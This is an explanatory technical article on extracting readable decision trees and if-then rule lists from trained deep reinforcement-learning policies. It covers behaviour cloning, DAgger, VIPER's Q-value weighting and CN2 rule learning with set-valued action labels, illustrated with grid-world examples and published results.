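# Distilling readable rules from trained deep reinforcement-learning policies

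## What does it mean to turn a trained policy into rules?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the action through a long series of calculations, using weights tuned during training. Such agents play video games and control simulated robots very well, but people usually cannot predict an agent's next action by inspecting its network. One remedy is to train the network and then fit a small set of if-then rules to its decisions. Researchers call this policy distillation or policy extraction.

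### A small example

Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, use a toy problem small enough to work through by hand. An agent walks on a 20-by-20 grid, with columns x numbered 0 to 19 from left to right and rows y numbered 0 to 19 from bottom to top. From any starting cell, it must reach the top right-hand corner. Its state is the cell it stands in, and its four actions are up, down, left and right. Every step earns a reward of −1, and stepping into one of a few muddy cells near the middle earns −10, so the agent does best by taking a short route that avoids the mud.

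A policy maps states to actions. Here, it gives the direction to move from each cell. The return is the total reward a policy collects in an episode, which is one run from start to finish. It equals r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and lower values make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum, and an agent two clean steps from the goal can collect −2.

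The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return of simply following the policy from there. Subtract one from the other and you have the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. For an agent at x = 18, y = 18 that follows a best policy afterwards, the numbers are these:

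| Action | Steps to the goal | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Up | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Left | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| Down | 4 | −4 | −2 |

Moving right and moving up are equally good here. Ties like this occur across most of the grid, and they complicate checking whether a rule set has copied a network correctly.

### Why knowing the weights is not enough

A table of 400 entries would hold the whole policy for the grid, but larger problems have too many possible inputs to list. In a Mario game that Coppens and colleagues also use, the input is 2,400 zeros and ones that describe the squares around the character, and a network turns them into a button press.

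Anyone with a trained network's weights can compute its action for any state, but that is far from understanding the policy. The difficulty appears even in cart-pole, a standard test problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state is just four numbers, the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, asked 15 people to work out by hand what various cart-pole policies would do. They simplified the neural policy's weights to make the arithmetic easier. When participants saw the real network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it, even though it had no hidden layer.

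Bigger networks are also harder to interpret because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so no one label fits them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the usual explanation, superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. The review adds that such mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. For policy networks in particular, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) argues that interpreting them neuron by neuron scales poorly.

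Some researchers now give a network's weights to a language model. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the model is given the weights as text and cannot run the network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats this with Anthropic's Claude on a set of networks that includes reinforcement-learning policies. Rule extraction mostly ignores the weights and instead runs the network on many states, records its outputs, and looks for a simpler description of the recorded behavior.

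### Teachers and students

The trained network is the teacher, which some papers call the oracle or the expert. The student is the model fitted to the teacher's decisions.

The first students were also neural networks. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) started from deep Q-networks, which estimate a Q-value for each possible action and take the action with the highest. They let each trained teacher play an Atari game, recorded the screens and the teacher's Q-values, and trained a new network on them. A student trained to reproduce the Q-values by minimizing squared error reached only 34% of the teacher's score in Breakout. The Q-values of different actions are often very close, so an error that barely affects the squared error can still change which action ranks highest. The researchers also tried dividing the teacher's Q-values by 0.01 before converting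 them into probabilities, which sharpens the preference for the best action. A student trained to match those probabilities reached 95%.

Rusu and colleagues distilled policies to make them more efficient. Over ten games, student networks with a fifteenth of the teacher's parameters played about as well as the teacher, and the smallest, with 4% of the parameters, averaged 84% of its score. But even the smallest student had 62,000 parameters, which is too many for a person to read.

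Later work kept the procedure but replaced the small network with a model that people can read. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) fitted decision trees with an algorithm called VIPER, mainly so that a computer could prove properties of the trees. Coppens and colleagues fitted ordered lists of rules for people to read.

All of this is post-hoc extraction, which leaves the teacher unchanged and produces a second, readable policy. The alternative is to learn a single policy that is readable from the start, as relational reinforcement learning does by learning logical rules about objects directly from reward. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that fit a readable substitute to an opaque policy and 54 that learn a readable policy directly. Half of the 34 substitutes are decision trees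 and only two are rule sets, while twelve of the 54 directly learned policies are rule-based, eight of them in first-order logic. Most of the surveyed work on logical rules therefore learns them directly rather than extracting them from a trained policy.

A system described as interpretable by design may still rely on post-hoc extraction. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, describe their agent as interpretable by design because it first converts the screen into named objects and relations between them. But they extract the rules that choose the action from a neural policy they have already trained, and this step can reduce performance. In Pong, with exact information about the objects, one of their networks averaged 19.0 points, while the rules extracted from it averaged 15.0.

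Having two policies also means choosing which one will act. If the student acts, the teacher was needed only for training, and the student should be judged by how well it performs. If the network acts and the rules are meant to explain it, the explanation is false wherever the two disagree. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) object that this whole family of methods explains the approximation and leaves the original policy as opaque as before.

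### One policy in three notations

If the same grid has a single muddy cell at x = 10, y = 10, a good policy is to go right until the last column and then up, except in the cell just left of the mud, where the agent should go up to avoid it.

A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no tests. In the definition that Silva and colleagues use, each test compares one feature of the state with one threshold, and each path ends in a leaf that holds an action:

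```
x ≤ 9?
  no:   x ≤ 18?
          yes:  right
          no:   up
  yes:  x ≤ 8?
          yes:  right
          no:   y ≤ 9?
                  yes:  right
                  no:   y ≤ 10?
                          yes:  up
                          no:   right
```

That takes five tests and six leaves, nearly all of them spent on fencing off one cell. A decision list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the action. Silva and colleagues define it as a lopsided tree, one in which a "yes" always leads straight to an action. Many rule learners also allow several conditions in one rule, and then the exception fits on a line:

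```
1. IF x = 9 AND y = 10 THEN up
2. IF x ≤ 18 THEN right
3. OTHERWISE up
```

The order carries part of the meaning. Read alone, rule 2 sends the agent into the mud. (Rules need not come in an order. The extraction method that Grandien and colleagues use produces an unordered set, whose rules vote on the action.)

Tree and list are both propositional, which means that their conditions test fixed features such as x and y. Nothing in either of them mentions mud. They contain the number 10, and a reader who did not know the map could only guess why. First-order rules have variables that stand for objects, and predicates, which are named properties and relations of those objects. With ":-" for "if", and reading from the top as before:

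```
1. up(agent)     :-  mud(M), next_on_right(M, agent)
2. right(agent)  :-  goal(G), on_right(G, agent)
3. up(agent)     :-  goal(G), above(G, agent)
```

On this grid, the three notations describe the same behaviour. But if the mud moves, the tree and the list still send the agent around the old cell, which is now clean, while the first-order rules still apply. The first-order rules can also fail, for example if the mud is directly above the agent. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) gives a first-order rule from a platform game: go right if the agent does not have the key and the key is on its right.

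This generality requires a person or another program to supply the predicates and detect the objects they apply to. Coppens and colleagues criticize relational reinforcement learning for this requirement, because the agent may be unable to express any good policy if the designer chooses the concepts badly.

### Fidelity, return and readability

A student can be judged on its fidelity, return and readability, and it can easily do well on one but poorly on another. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, its actions match the teacher's on a stated set of states. For policies that name one action per state, fidelity on a set D is the share of states s in D for which student(s) = teacher(s). Return is the reward the student earns when it acts by itself. Readability is how well a person can follow the rules. One strict version is simulatability, which is how easily someone can work out by hand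 what the policy will do.

Clear the mud off the grid, and let the teacher go up to the top row and then right. Leaving out the goal itself, 399 cells remain. Here are three possible students:

| Student | Cells where it matches the teacher | Starting cells from which it reaches the goal | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to the last column, then up | 38 | 399 | 2 |
| Same as the teacher, except left in the cell beside the goal | 398 | 19 | 3 |
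| One rule for each cell, copied from the teacher | 399 | 399 | 399 |

The student that goes right first agrees with the teacher in under a tenth of the cells, but it earns the same return from every start because both always take a shortest path. It is a perfect controller but a nearly worthless description of what the teacher does. The student with one wrong cell has a fidelity of 99.7%, yet from 380 of the 399 starts it moves back and forth beside the goal forever. When fidelity is measured on the cells this student visits during a long run of such moves, it falls towards 50%, which is why imitation methods such as DAgger collect training data from the student's own runs. The copy with 399 rules has perfect fidelity and return. Anyone can look up a cell in it, but few people would learn from it that the policy is "up, then right".

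Real systems show the same gaps. In the game Q*bert, one of Rusu and colleagues' students scored 155% of its teacher's score, which it could not have done by copying every move. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report a similar result on a lunar-landing task, where the extracted tree averaged 233 and the network 149. They suspect that the network had overfitted. By contrast, Silva and colleagues fitted an ordinary decision tree to a cart-pole agent's recorded decisions, and the tree averaged 66 on a task where their best agents scored the full 500. A tree can do much better on cart-pole, since Ringer and Tokic's, which they allowed up to 1,024 leaves, reached 488. The first ten rules that Coppens and colleagues drew from their Mario agent are short and clear, but following them makes Mario jump so often that he does not reach the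 end of the level.

Readability can also vary while the return stays the same. In one of their last pruning steps on cart-pole, Ringer and Tokic cut a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. Bastani and colleagues needed only three nodes for a perfect score on their version of cart-pole, and 769 for a perfect score at Pong. A patient reader can trace a single decision through a 769-node tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore accepts that deep VIPER trees are explainable, but says they are not interpretable in the sense of simulatability, because people cannot carry out the computation themselves.

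## Why is copying the network's actions not enough?

The simplest way to fit a student is to let the teacher run, record each state and the action it takes there, and give the record to a supervised learning algorithm. The algorithm searches for a tree or rule set that predicts the action from the state with as few errors as possible. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. It needs no reward signal and no access to the teacher once the recording ends, and it works well if the student can copy the teacher almost perfectly. But a student small enough to read usually can't, and each mistake it makes changes which state comes next.

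### How errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. A policy breaks this assumption because its own actions determine which states it encounters. Suppose a decision tree trained to copy a cart-pole network pushes the cart the wrong way once, and the pole tilts further than it ever did under the network. The training data contain no examples at that angle, so the tree's next action comes from a rule fitted to other states and may well tilt the pole further.

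Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let an episode last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and write J for a policy's expected total cost. If the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states on the teacher's own runs, then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

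One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can spoil. Take T = 100 and ε = 0.001. If the student lost one unit per mistake and then got back on course, it would lose about 0.1 per episode. The bound allows a loss of up to 10. This is a worst case. Some problems show this quadratic growth, but cloning can work fine on tasks where small mistakes correct themselves.

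Two video games illustrate this failure. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human drove laps of a floating track and a simple linear controller learned to steer from the images. Ross and colleagues found that more laps did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off, because the laps were all alike and the controller could not learn from them how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the data had no examples of Mario standing right against one. The cloned controller often walked into an obstacle and stayed there, and extra data from the same teacher did not help.

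### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect states by letting the student act, and to label them with what the teacher would have done. They call it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run the teacher for some episodes and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a student to the record.
3. Run the student and record the states it visits, including those that its mistakes lead to.
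4. Label each of these states with the teacher's action, and discard the student's.
5. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new student to the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, then keep the student that does best in a separate test.

On the kart track, this method produced a controller that never fell off after 15 iterations. In a more general version, the teacher takes some of the steps during data collection, and its share shrinks with each iteration. This helps when early students are so bad that they collect many useless states, such as ones where Mario is permanently stuck. When the teacher's share was halved each iteration, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, compared with 2,980 for the simple version.

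DAgger would collect many corrections for the student that goes wrong only in the cell beside the goal in the mud-free grid. Each of the teacher's runs contains that cell at most once, but the student's own runs keep returning to it, and every visit adds another example labelled "right".

DAgger suits distillation because a trained network can quickly label as many states as needed, which a human expert can't. But DAgger requires running each student policy in the real environment or a simulator, and a bad early student may do damage in the real environment.

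The guarantee for DAgger is

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the average error of the best available student on all the states collected over N iterations, and O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows with T instead of T². When one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u grows with T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

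### Weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger counts every disagreement with the network as one error. Bastani and colleagues object that this wastes information, because a deep Q-network gives a value for every action as well as a choice. Their algorithm, Q-DAgger, uses those values to weight each state.

To derive the weight, suppose the student acts for one step in state s and the teacher takes over from the next. Write V\* and Q\* for the teacher's values. The expected return is then Q\*(s, student(s)), whereas it would have been V\*(s) if the teacher had acted from the start. The difference is what the student's one action costs:

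ℓ(s) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, student(s))

This is the negative of the advantage of the student's action. If the student acts for the first k steps and the teacher finishes the episode, increasing k by one lowers the expected return by the expected ℓ in the state where the student takes its extra action. Adding these decreases from k = 0 to the full episode cancels the intermediate returns, so the expected sum of ℓ over the student's own run exactly equals the teacher's return minus the student's. The student can therefore disagree with the teacher any number of times and still get the same return, as long as ℓ is zero wherever they disagree.

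The trouble with ℓ as a training target is that it depends on which wrong action the student picks, and in general it is not convex. (A convex loss has no false minima in which an optimiser can get stuck.) Bastani and colleagues therefore replace it with something larger but simpler. Whatever the student does in s, it can't lose more than the worst action there would lose:

w(s) = V\*(s) − minₐ Q\*(s, a)

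So ℓ(s) is at most w(s) when the student disagrees with the teacher, and zero when it agrees. The problem is again one of counting errors, but with each error weighted by its state. The weight is close to zero where all the actions are about equally good, and large in critical states, where a wrong action loses much of the remaining reward. In cart-pole, a wrong push hardly matters while the pole is upright and still, because the next push can undo it, but it matters a great deal when the pole is about to tip past recovery.

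On the grid with one muddy cell at x = 10, y = 10, the best route from the cell to the left of the mud takes 19 steps, so V\* = −19. Moving right into the mud gives a reward of −10 and leaves 18 more steps, so its Q-value is −28 and the weight is the difference, 9. At x = 18, y = 18, the best actions have a Q-value of −2 and the worst −4, so the weight is 2. An error beside the mud therefore counts 4.5 times as much as an error at x = 18, y = 18.

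Some teachers output only a probability for each action instead of Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of the Q-value, assuming that an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. This is risky because a network can be very confident about a choice that hardly affects the return.

### One disagreement that costs everything

Bastani and colleagues built a small problem to show how poorly a policy's error count can predict its return. The states form a row from s₋ₖ on the left to sₖ on the right, and the agent starts in the middle, at s₀. An episode lasts T = 3(k + 1) steps. The right end gives a reward of T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The left end gives no reward, but from the state just before it the agent can step down into a side state that gives a reward of T.

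Take k = 9 and α = 0.5, so that T = 30. The teacher walks left for eight steps, turns down at s₋₈ and earns 30. Suppose the only students available are one that always goes left and one that always goes right:

| Student | States visited in the row | States where it disagrees with the teacher | Return | Sum of ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 10 | 9 | 29.5 | 0.5 |

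The student that always goes left copies the teacher for eight steps, then misses the turn, walks off the end and earns no reward. The student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher until the last state, where there is only one way to go, but it earns almost the full reward. Its first eight wrong moves don't reduce the reward available, because a teacher that took over after any of them would still have time to walk back and collect the 30. The ninth commits it to the right-hand end, which lowers the reward by 0.5. An algorithm that minimises the number of errors therefore chooses the student that always goes left, even though it earns nothing, while one that minimises ℓ chooses the student that always goes right.

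The example supports ℓ strongly, but it supports the weight w less well. As Bastani and colleagues define the problem, an agent that tries an unavailable action, such as stepping down from the middle of the row, immediately ends the episode with no reward. The lowest Q-value is then 0 in every state where either student disagrees with the teacher, so w is 30 in all of them. The weighted error count is 30 for always left and 270 for always right, the same wrong ranking as before. If the minimum covers only the available actions, w is 30 at s₋₈, 0.5 at s₈ and 0 in the other states, and the ranking is correct. The weight can thus depend heavily on a terrible action that no student would ever take.

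### VIPER

VIPER adapts Q-DAgger to decision trees. It needs the teacher, the teacher's Q-values, a number of iterations N and a number of runs per iteration M. It starts with an empty dataset, and each iteration goes as follows:

1. Sample M runs, with the teacher acting in the first iteration and the latest tree acting after that. Label every state with the teacher's action.
2. Add these examples to the dataset.
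3. Draw a new training set from the dataset, choosing each example with probability proportional to w(s).
4. Fit a tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down and picks, at each node, the threshold test that best separates the actions.

After N iterations, VIPER compares all N trees and returns the best.

Because step 3 resamples the states by weight, CART can be used unchanged. A state with weight 9 appears on average 4.5 times as often as a state with weight 2, so errors on it count more. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 iterations of 10 runs each. Their teacher was a deep Q-network that took images of the screen as input, while the tree received seven numbers extracted from those images, such as the position and velocity of the ball. Teacher and student can have different inputs because VIPER needs only the teacher's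 action and Q-values at each recorded moment.

The return bound, with J now standing for the negative of the return, is

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε_N + Õ(1)

where Õ(1) hides logarithmic factors. It holds with high probability for the best of the N students if N is large enough, and the N required grows with the square of T. The factor u from DAgger's bound has gone, but partly because ε_N now means something else. It is the lowest average weighted loss that a student could reach on the collected states, so the stakes have moved inside it. The gain is real if the student is accurate in critical states. Its loss then grows in proportion to T, whereas on tasks with such states DAgger's bound grows with T² however accurate the student is there.

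This theorem covers Q-DAgger with a convex loss, but VIPER trains decision trees, whose loss is not convex. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no online learning algorithm for trees has the guarantees that DAgger's proof requires, so refitting a tree to all the data in each iteration is a heuristic. CART can also miss the best tree of a given size because it chooses one test at a time. Evidence that VIPER works therefore has to come from experiments.

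### Fitting the tree to advantages

Q-DAgger treats all wrong actions in a state alike. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) instead fit the tree to the exact cost ℓ. They assign every action in each recorded state a cost equal to the negative of its advantage, and each leaf of the tree takes the action with the lowest total cost over the states that reach it.

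The grid shows the difference. Suppose the teacher moves up in two cells, the one at x = 18, y = 18 and the one just left of the mud, and the student does something else. The three training objectives count the disagreement like this:

| Cell | Student's action | Cloning or DAgger | Q-DAgger | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 18, y = 18 | Right | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x = 18, y = 18 | Left | 1 | 2 | 2 |
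| Left of the mud | Left | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Left of the mud | Right (into the mud) | 1 | 9 | 9 |

In the first row, the student's action is as good as the teacher's, but only the advantage objective assigns it zero loss. This should also make the tree easier to read, because the tree can use its tests for other decisions instead of reproducing arbitrary choices between equally good actions.

Costs of this kind can leave the algorithm with no basis for choosing a test. If the same action has the lowest cost on both sides of every possible test, no single test lowers the total cost, even though a good first test might make a useful second one possible. Li and colleagues therefore score tests by the entropy of the costs, which measures how evenly the costs are spread over the actions. Entropy still differs between tests when the lowest-cost action is the same throughout.

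A more serious difficulty concerns the choice of states. The exact formula adds up advantages over the states that the student visits, but Li and colleagues want to use only recordings of the teacher. The substitution is fair if the student stays close to the teacher's path, and a small tree often strays from it. Their second version adds a fixed penalty for every disagreement, which mixes cloning back in. The cart-pole results show how much small trees need it. These are average returns out of a possible 200:

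| Maximum nodes | Cloning | Advantage only | Advantage plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 199.2 | 194.7 |

Li and colleagues tested their algorithms on three control tasks with six tree sizes, and report that they had the highest return in 15 of 18 settings. That figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because it takes the best of four variants, and they chose the size of the penalty by looking at the returns. The failure of trees fitted to the teacher's raw Q-values is clearer. These trees never got above 27 on cart-pole and always earned the minimum score on the other two tasks. Rusu and colleagues had similarly found that a neural student trained on raw Q-values did badly at Breakout.

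Li and colleagues also tried two larger problems with about 200 inputs each, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator. In the fighting game, the network averaged 194.2, the tree trained with advantages and a penalty 195.2, and the cloned tree 187.7. In the simulator, the scores were 16.6, 16.0 and 15.4, in the same order. These gaps are smaller than the variation in each method's scores. The cloned tree came within about 7% of the network both times, so compounding errors do not always lower the score much.

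The trees differed more in what they tested. To choose an attack in the fighting game, the advantage-based tree relied mainly on the status of the agent's combos, which are chains of strikes that the opponent can't interrupt. The cloned tree relied on more basic information, such as distance. Li and colleagues consider the advantage-based tree's explanation more reasonable. It does fit the game's strategy better, but that doesn't mean it accurately describes the network.

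Explanation is also their reason for avoiding the student's runs. DAgger and VIPER train the tree partly on states from those runs, which the teacher might never meet. This helps if the tree will act in the network's place, because it needs to handle its own mistakes, but rules about situations the network never gets into are less useful for explaining the network. On Pong, a version of the advantage method that learned only from the teacher's runs performed about as well as VIPER, and the states it visited were much more like the teacher's. Their distance from the teacher's states was 0.087, against 0.345 for VIPER, on a measure that is zero when the distributions are identical.

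### Does the weighting help?

The main evidence for VIPER's weights is a comparison with plain DAgger on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Bastani and colleagues trained trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and looked for the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

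The DAgger tree is about ten times larger than the VIPER tree at a perfect score and 27 times larger at a score of 20. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are probably smaller because it prioritizes critical states. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) accepts that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but argues that they still don't offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

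In the later paper *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler and colleagues did not find the advantage on the original Atari version of Pong. Q-DAgger and DAgger trees with the same number of nodes did about equally well on average. On simpler control tasks, the two methods also reached similar values of the weighted loss, which is stronger evidence against the advantage because Q-DAgger is designed to reduce that loss.

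Kohler and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the conflict with the earlier result. The Q-values may have been poor estimates. Their trees used oblique splits, which here test the difference between two features, such as the player's current and previous position. They also limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. In addition, their weight formula appears to replace the original's V(s) with the average Q-value over the actions, so the two experiments may not have tested quite the same thing. Kohler and colleagues still use the weights when a teacher has Q-values and a fixed set of actions, because weighting has the better theoretical guarantee.

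Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a doctoral thesis about training trees directly with the methods used for neural networks, cites this finding and adds a comparison on small trees. The figures first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). They are average returns over 25 trials, for trees at most five or eight tests deep:

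| Task | Network | Unweighted, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 5 | Unweighted, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 457 | 476 | 480 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −97 | −77 | −75 | −75 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −197 | −200 | −150 | −169 |

VIPER performs better on Acrobot at depth 5, but otherwise the methods perform about equally well. The results on five small grid-world tasks look similar. Marton also points out that VIPER's perfect cart-pole score in the original work came from an easier version of the task, with 200 steps instead of 500 and less randomness.

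Marton describes the unweighted trees as a version of DAgger, but the method described in the thesis is behaviour cloning, with a tree fitted to 25 runs of the finished network (about 12,500 state-action pairs). VIPER uses both the student's runs and the weights, while this method uses neither, so the table is a poor test of the weights alone. It does suggest that with trees this small, the size of the tree matters more than the choice of training data. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes more generally that a distilled tree performs poorly when trees approximate the expert poorly. Both methods fail completely on lunar lander, but the failure is not inherent to trees, since Ringer and Tokic extracted one that did well on a lunar-landing task.

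The results of Li and colleagues on the three control tasks provide a cleaner test of the weights. They fitted some trees by plain cloning and others by cloning with VIPER's resampling, all without student runs. Plain cloning earned the higher return in 13 of the 18 settings and the resampled version in 3, with 2 ties. Many of the differences are small, but they give no sign that the weights help. The student's runs do help. On Pong, VIPER without them averaged −7.6, against a perfect 21.0.

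The evidence is therefore stronger for collecting data from the student's own runs than for weighting those data. The original Pong result may still hold for large trees and a teacher with accurate Q-values, but none of the later comparisons reproduces it. For a tree small enough to read, plain DAgger is a reasonable default.

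## How are if-then rules mined from a policy's decisions?

The methods for collecting states work equally well for trees and rules, but the two learners use the states differently. CART divides the whole state space into regions and assigns an action to each. A rule learner searches for one good rule, sets aside the states it covers, and starts again on the rest. Coppens and colleagues prefer rules because they consider them as expressive as trees but more compact. They also find it more natural to tell a rule learner that several actions are equally good in a state.

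### One rule at a time

Their starting point is CN2, an algorithm that Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, designed to learn short, comprehensible rules from noisy data. In policy extraction, each training example is a recorded state with the teacher's action. CN2 builds a decision list like this:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions and therefore covers every example.
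2. Add one test to it, such as x ≤ 18 or y = 10, in every possible way, and score each resulting rule.
3. Keep the best few rules, extend each by one more test, and continue until the rules reach a maximum length or stop being worth extending. Take the best rule found along the way, and give it the most common action among the examples it covers.
4. Add this rule to the end of the list and remove the examples it covers.
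5. Return to step 1 with the remaining examples. When no rule is good enough or too few examples are left, finish with a default rule that has no conditions.

Steps 1 to 3 are a beam search, and the number of rules kept in step 3 is the beam width. Clark and Niblett point out that with a width of one, CN2 grows a rule the way a tree learner grows a single branch. A wider beam can find a pair of tests that work well together even if neither looks like the best first choice.

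The order of the rules matters because of step 4. CN2 learns the fifth rule only from examples that the first four don't cover, so it may be badly wrong about the examples they do cover. Clark and Niblett acknowledge that this makes ordered lists harder to understand.

The algorithm also needs a way to score rules. Clark and Niblett used entropy, which is lowest when all the covered examples have the same action. Coppens and colleagues use weighted relative accuracy (WRA), which also rewards a rule for covering many examples. Let E be the number of examples left in the training set, and P the number of those for which the rule's action is correct. Let Ê and P̂ be the same two counts among the examples that the rule covers. Then

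WRA = (Ê / E) × (P̂ / Ê − P / E)

The first factor is the rule's coverage, and the second is how much more accurate the rule is than always taking the same action. Their product is the number of correct examples beyond what a random selection of the same size would contain, divided by E.

WRA produces much shorter lists. Todorovski, Flach and Lavrač (2000), in *Predictive Performance of Weighted Relative Accuracy*, compared it with plain accuracy as CN2's score on 23 datasets. The average ordered list shrank from 33 rules to fewer than 5, while the error on new examples rose from 15% to 20%. The shorter lists may be worth the extra error for a human reader, but on some datasets the error rose much more, such as from under 3% to 30% on tic-tac-toe positions. WRA did especially badly when some classes were rare, and when the features were discrete rather than continuous, because each extra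 condition then cuts the coverage sharply. Both problems could affect a Mario agent that mostly jumps and sees squares that each have one of 24 possible contents.

### More than one correct action

An ordinary training set gives each state a single correct action, so a learner needs extra rules to reproduce the teacher's arbitrary choices between equally good actions. Coppens and colleagues therefore give each state a set of acceptable actions. An action a belongs to the set if

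π(s, a) ≥ 0.9 × (the highest probability of any action in s)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s. If the teacher gives jump a probability of 0.40 and right 0.37, the cutoff is 0.36 and both are acceptable.

The score keeps the same form, but P is now the number of states in which the rule's action is acceptable. If up and right are both acceptable in a state, that state is a correct example for a rule that chooses either action. Coppens and colleagues call this version WRA_set.

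Take 100 states, of which 40 accept only up, 30 accept only right and 30 accept both. A rule that moves right covers 5, 25 and 20 of them respectively, or 50 in all. Right is acceptable in 45 of those 50 states and in 60 of the full 100, so

WRA_set = 50/100 × (45/50 − 60/100) = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

If each tied state had to have a single label, and half of them were labeled "right", the rule would be correct in 25 + 10 = 35 of its 50 states, and 45% of the full set would be labeled "right". The score would fall to 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.45) = 0.125.

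The lower number matters less than the change in which rule scores best:

| States covered by a rule that moves right | WRA_set | WRA with ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 up only, 25 right only, 20 both | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| All 60 in which right is acceptable | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 30 right only, plus the 15 tied states labelled "right" | 0.18 | 0.2475 |

With set-valued labels, the best possible rule for "right" covers every state in which right is acceptable. If ties are split at random instead, the best rule separates tied states labelled "right" from those labelled "up", although they don't really differ. A learner that maximizes the score therefore adds conditions just to fit random labels. In an earlier workshop version, Coppens and colleagues show this effect on artificial data with two labels, where either label is acceptable for some points. The standard score produced seven rules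 and WRA_set produced three, including the default rule in each case.

This method depends on the teacher's probabilities reflecting how good the actions are. Partly for this reason, Coppens and colleagues trained their teacher with Bootstrapped Dual Policy Iteration (BDPI), which gives similar probabilities to actions of similar quality and probabilities near zero to clearly worse ones. Other algorithms may produce a network that gives one of two equally good actions a much higher probability, and the 90% threshold would then fail to identify them as equally good.

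The threshold fails when applied directly to negative Q-values, like those on the grid, although Coppens and colleagues suggest that it also works on Q-values. At x = 18, y = 18, the best actions have a Q-value of −2, which is below the threshold of −1.8 (90% of −2), so even they would fail. Coppens and colleagues also suggest first converting the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function, which avoids the problem. Softmax makes each probability proportional to e raised to the Q-value, so up and right get 0.44 each, and left and down get 0.06 each.

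### Around the mud

Without the mud, 361 of the grid's 399 non-goal cells accept both up and right. The 19 other cells in the top row accept only right, and the 19 in the last column accept only up. The rule "if x ≤ 18, go right" is therefore correct in all 380 cells it covers. With ties broken at random, it would match only about 52% of the labels, and a rule for a patch of cells that happened to draw mostly one label could beat it. When Coppens and colleagues gave standard CN2 such labels for the muddy grid, it divided the map into several sectors, some for going up and others for going right. The set-valued version needed two rules:

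```
1. IF x ≤ 18 THEN right
2. IF x = 19 THEN up
```

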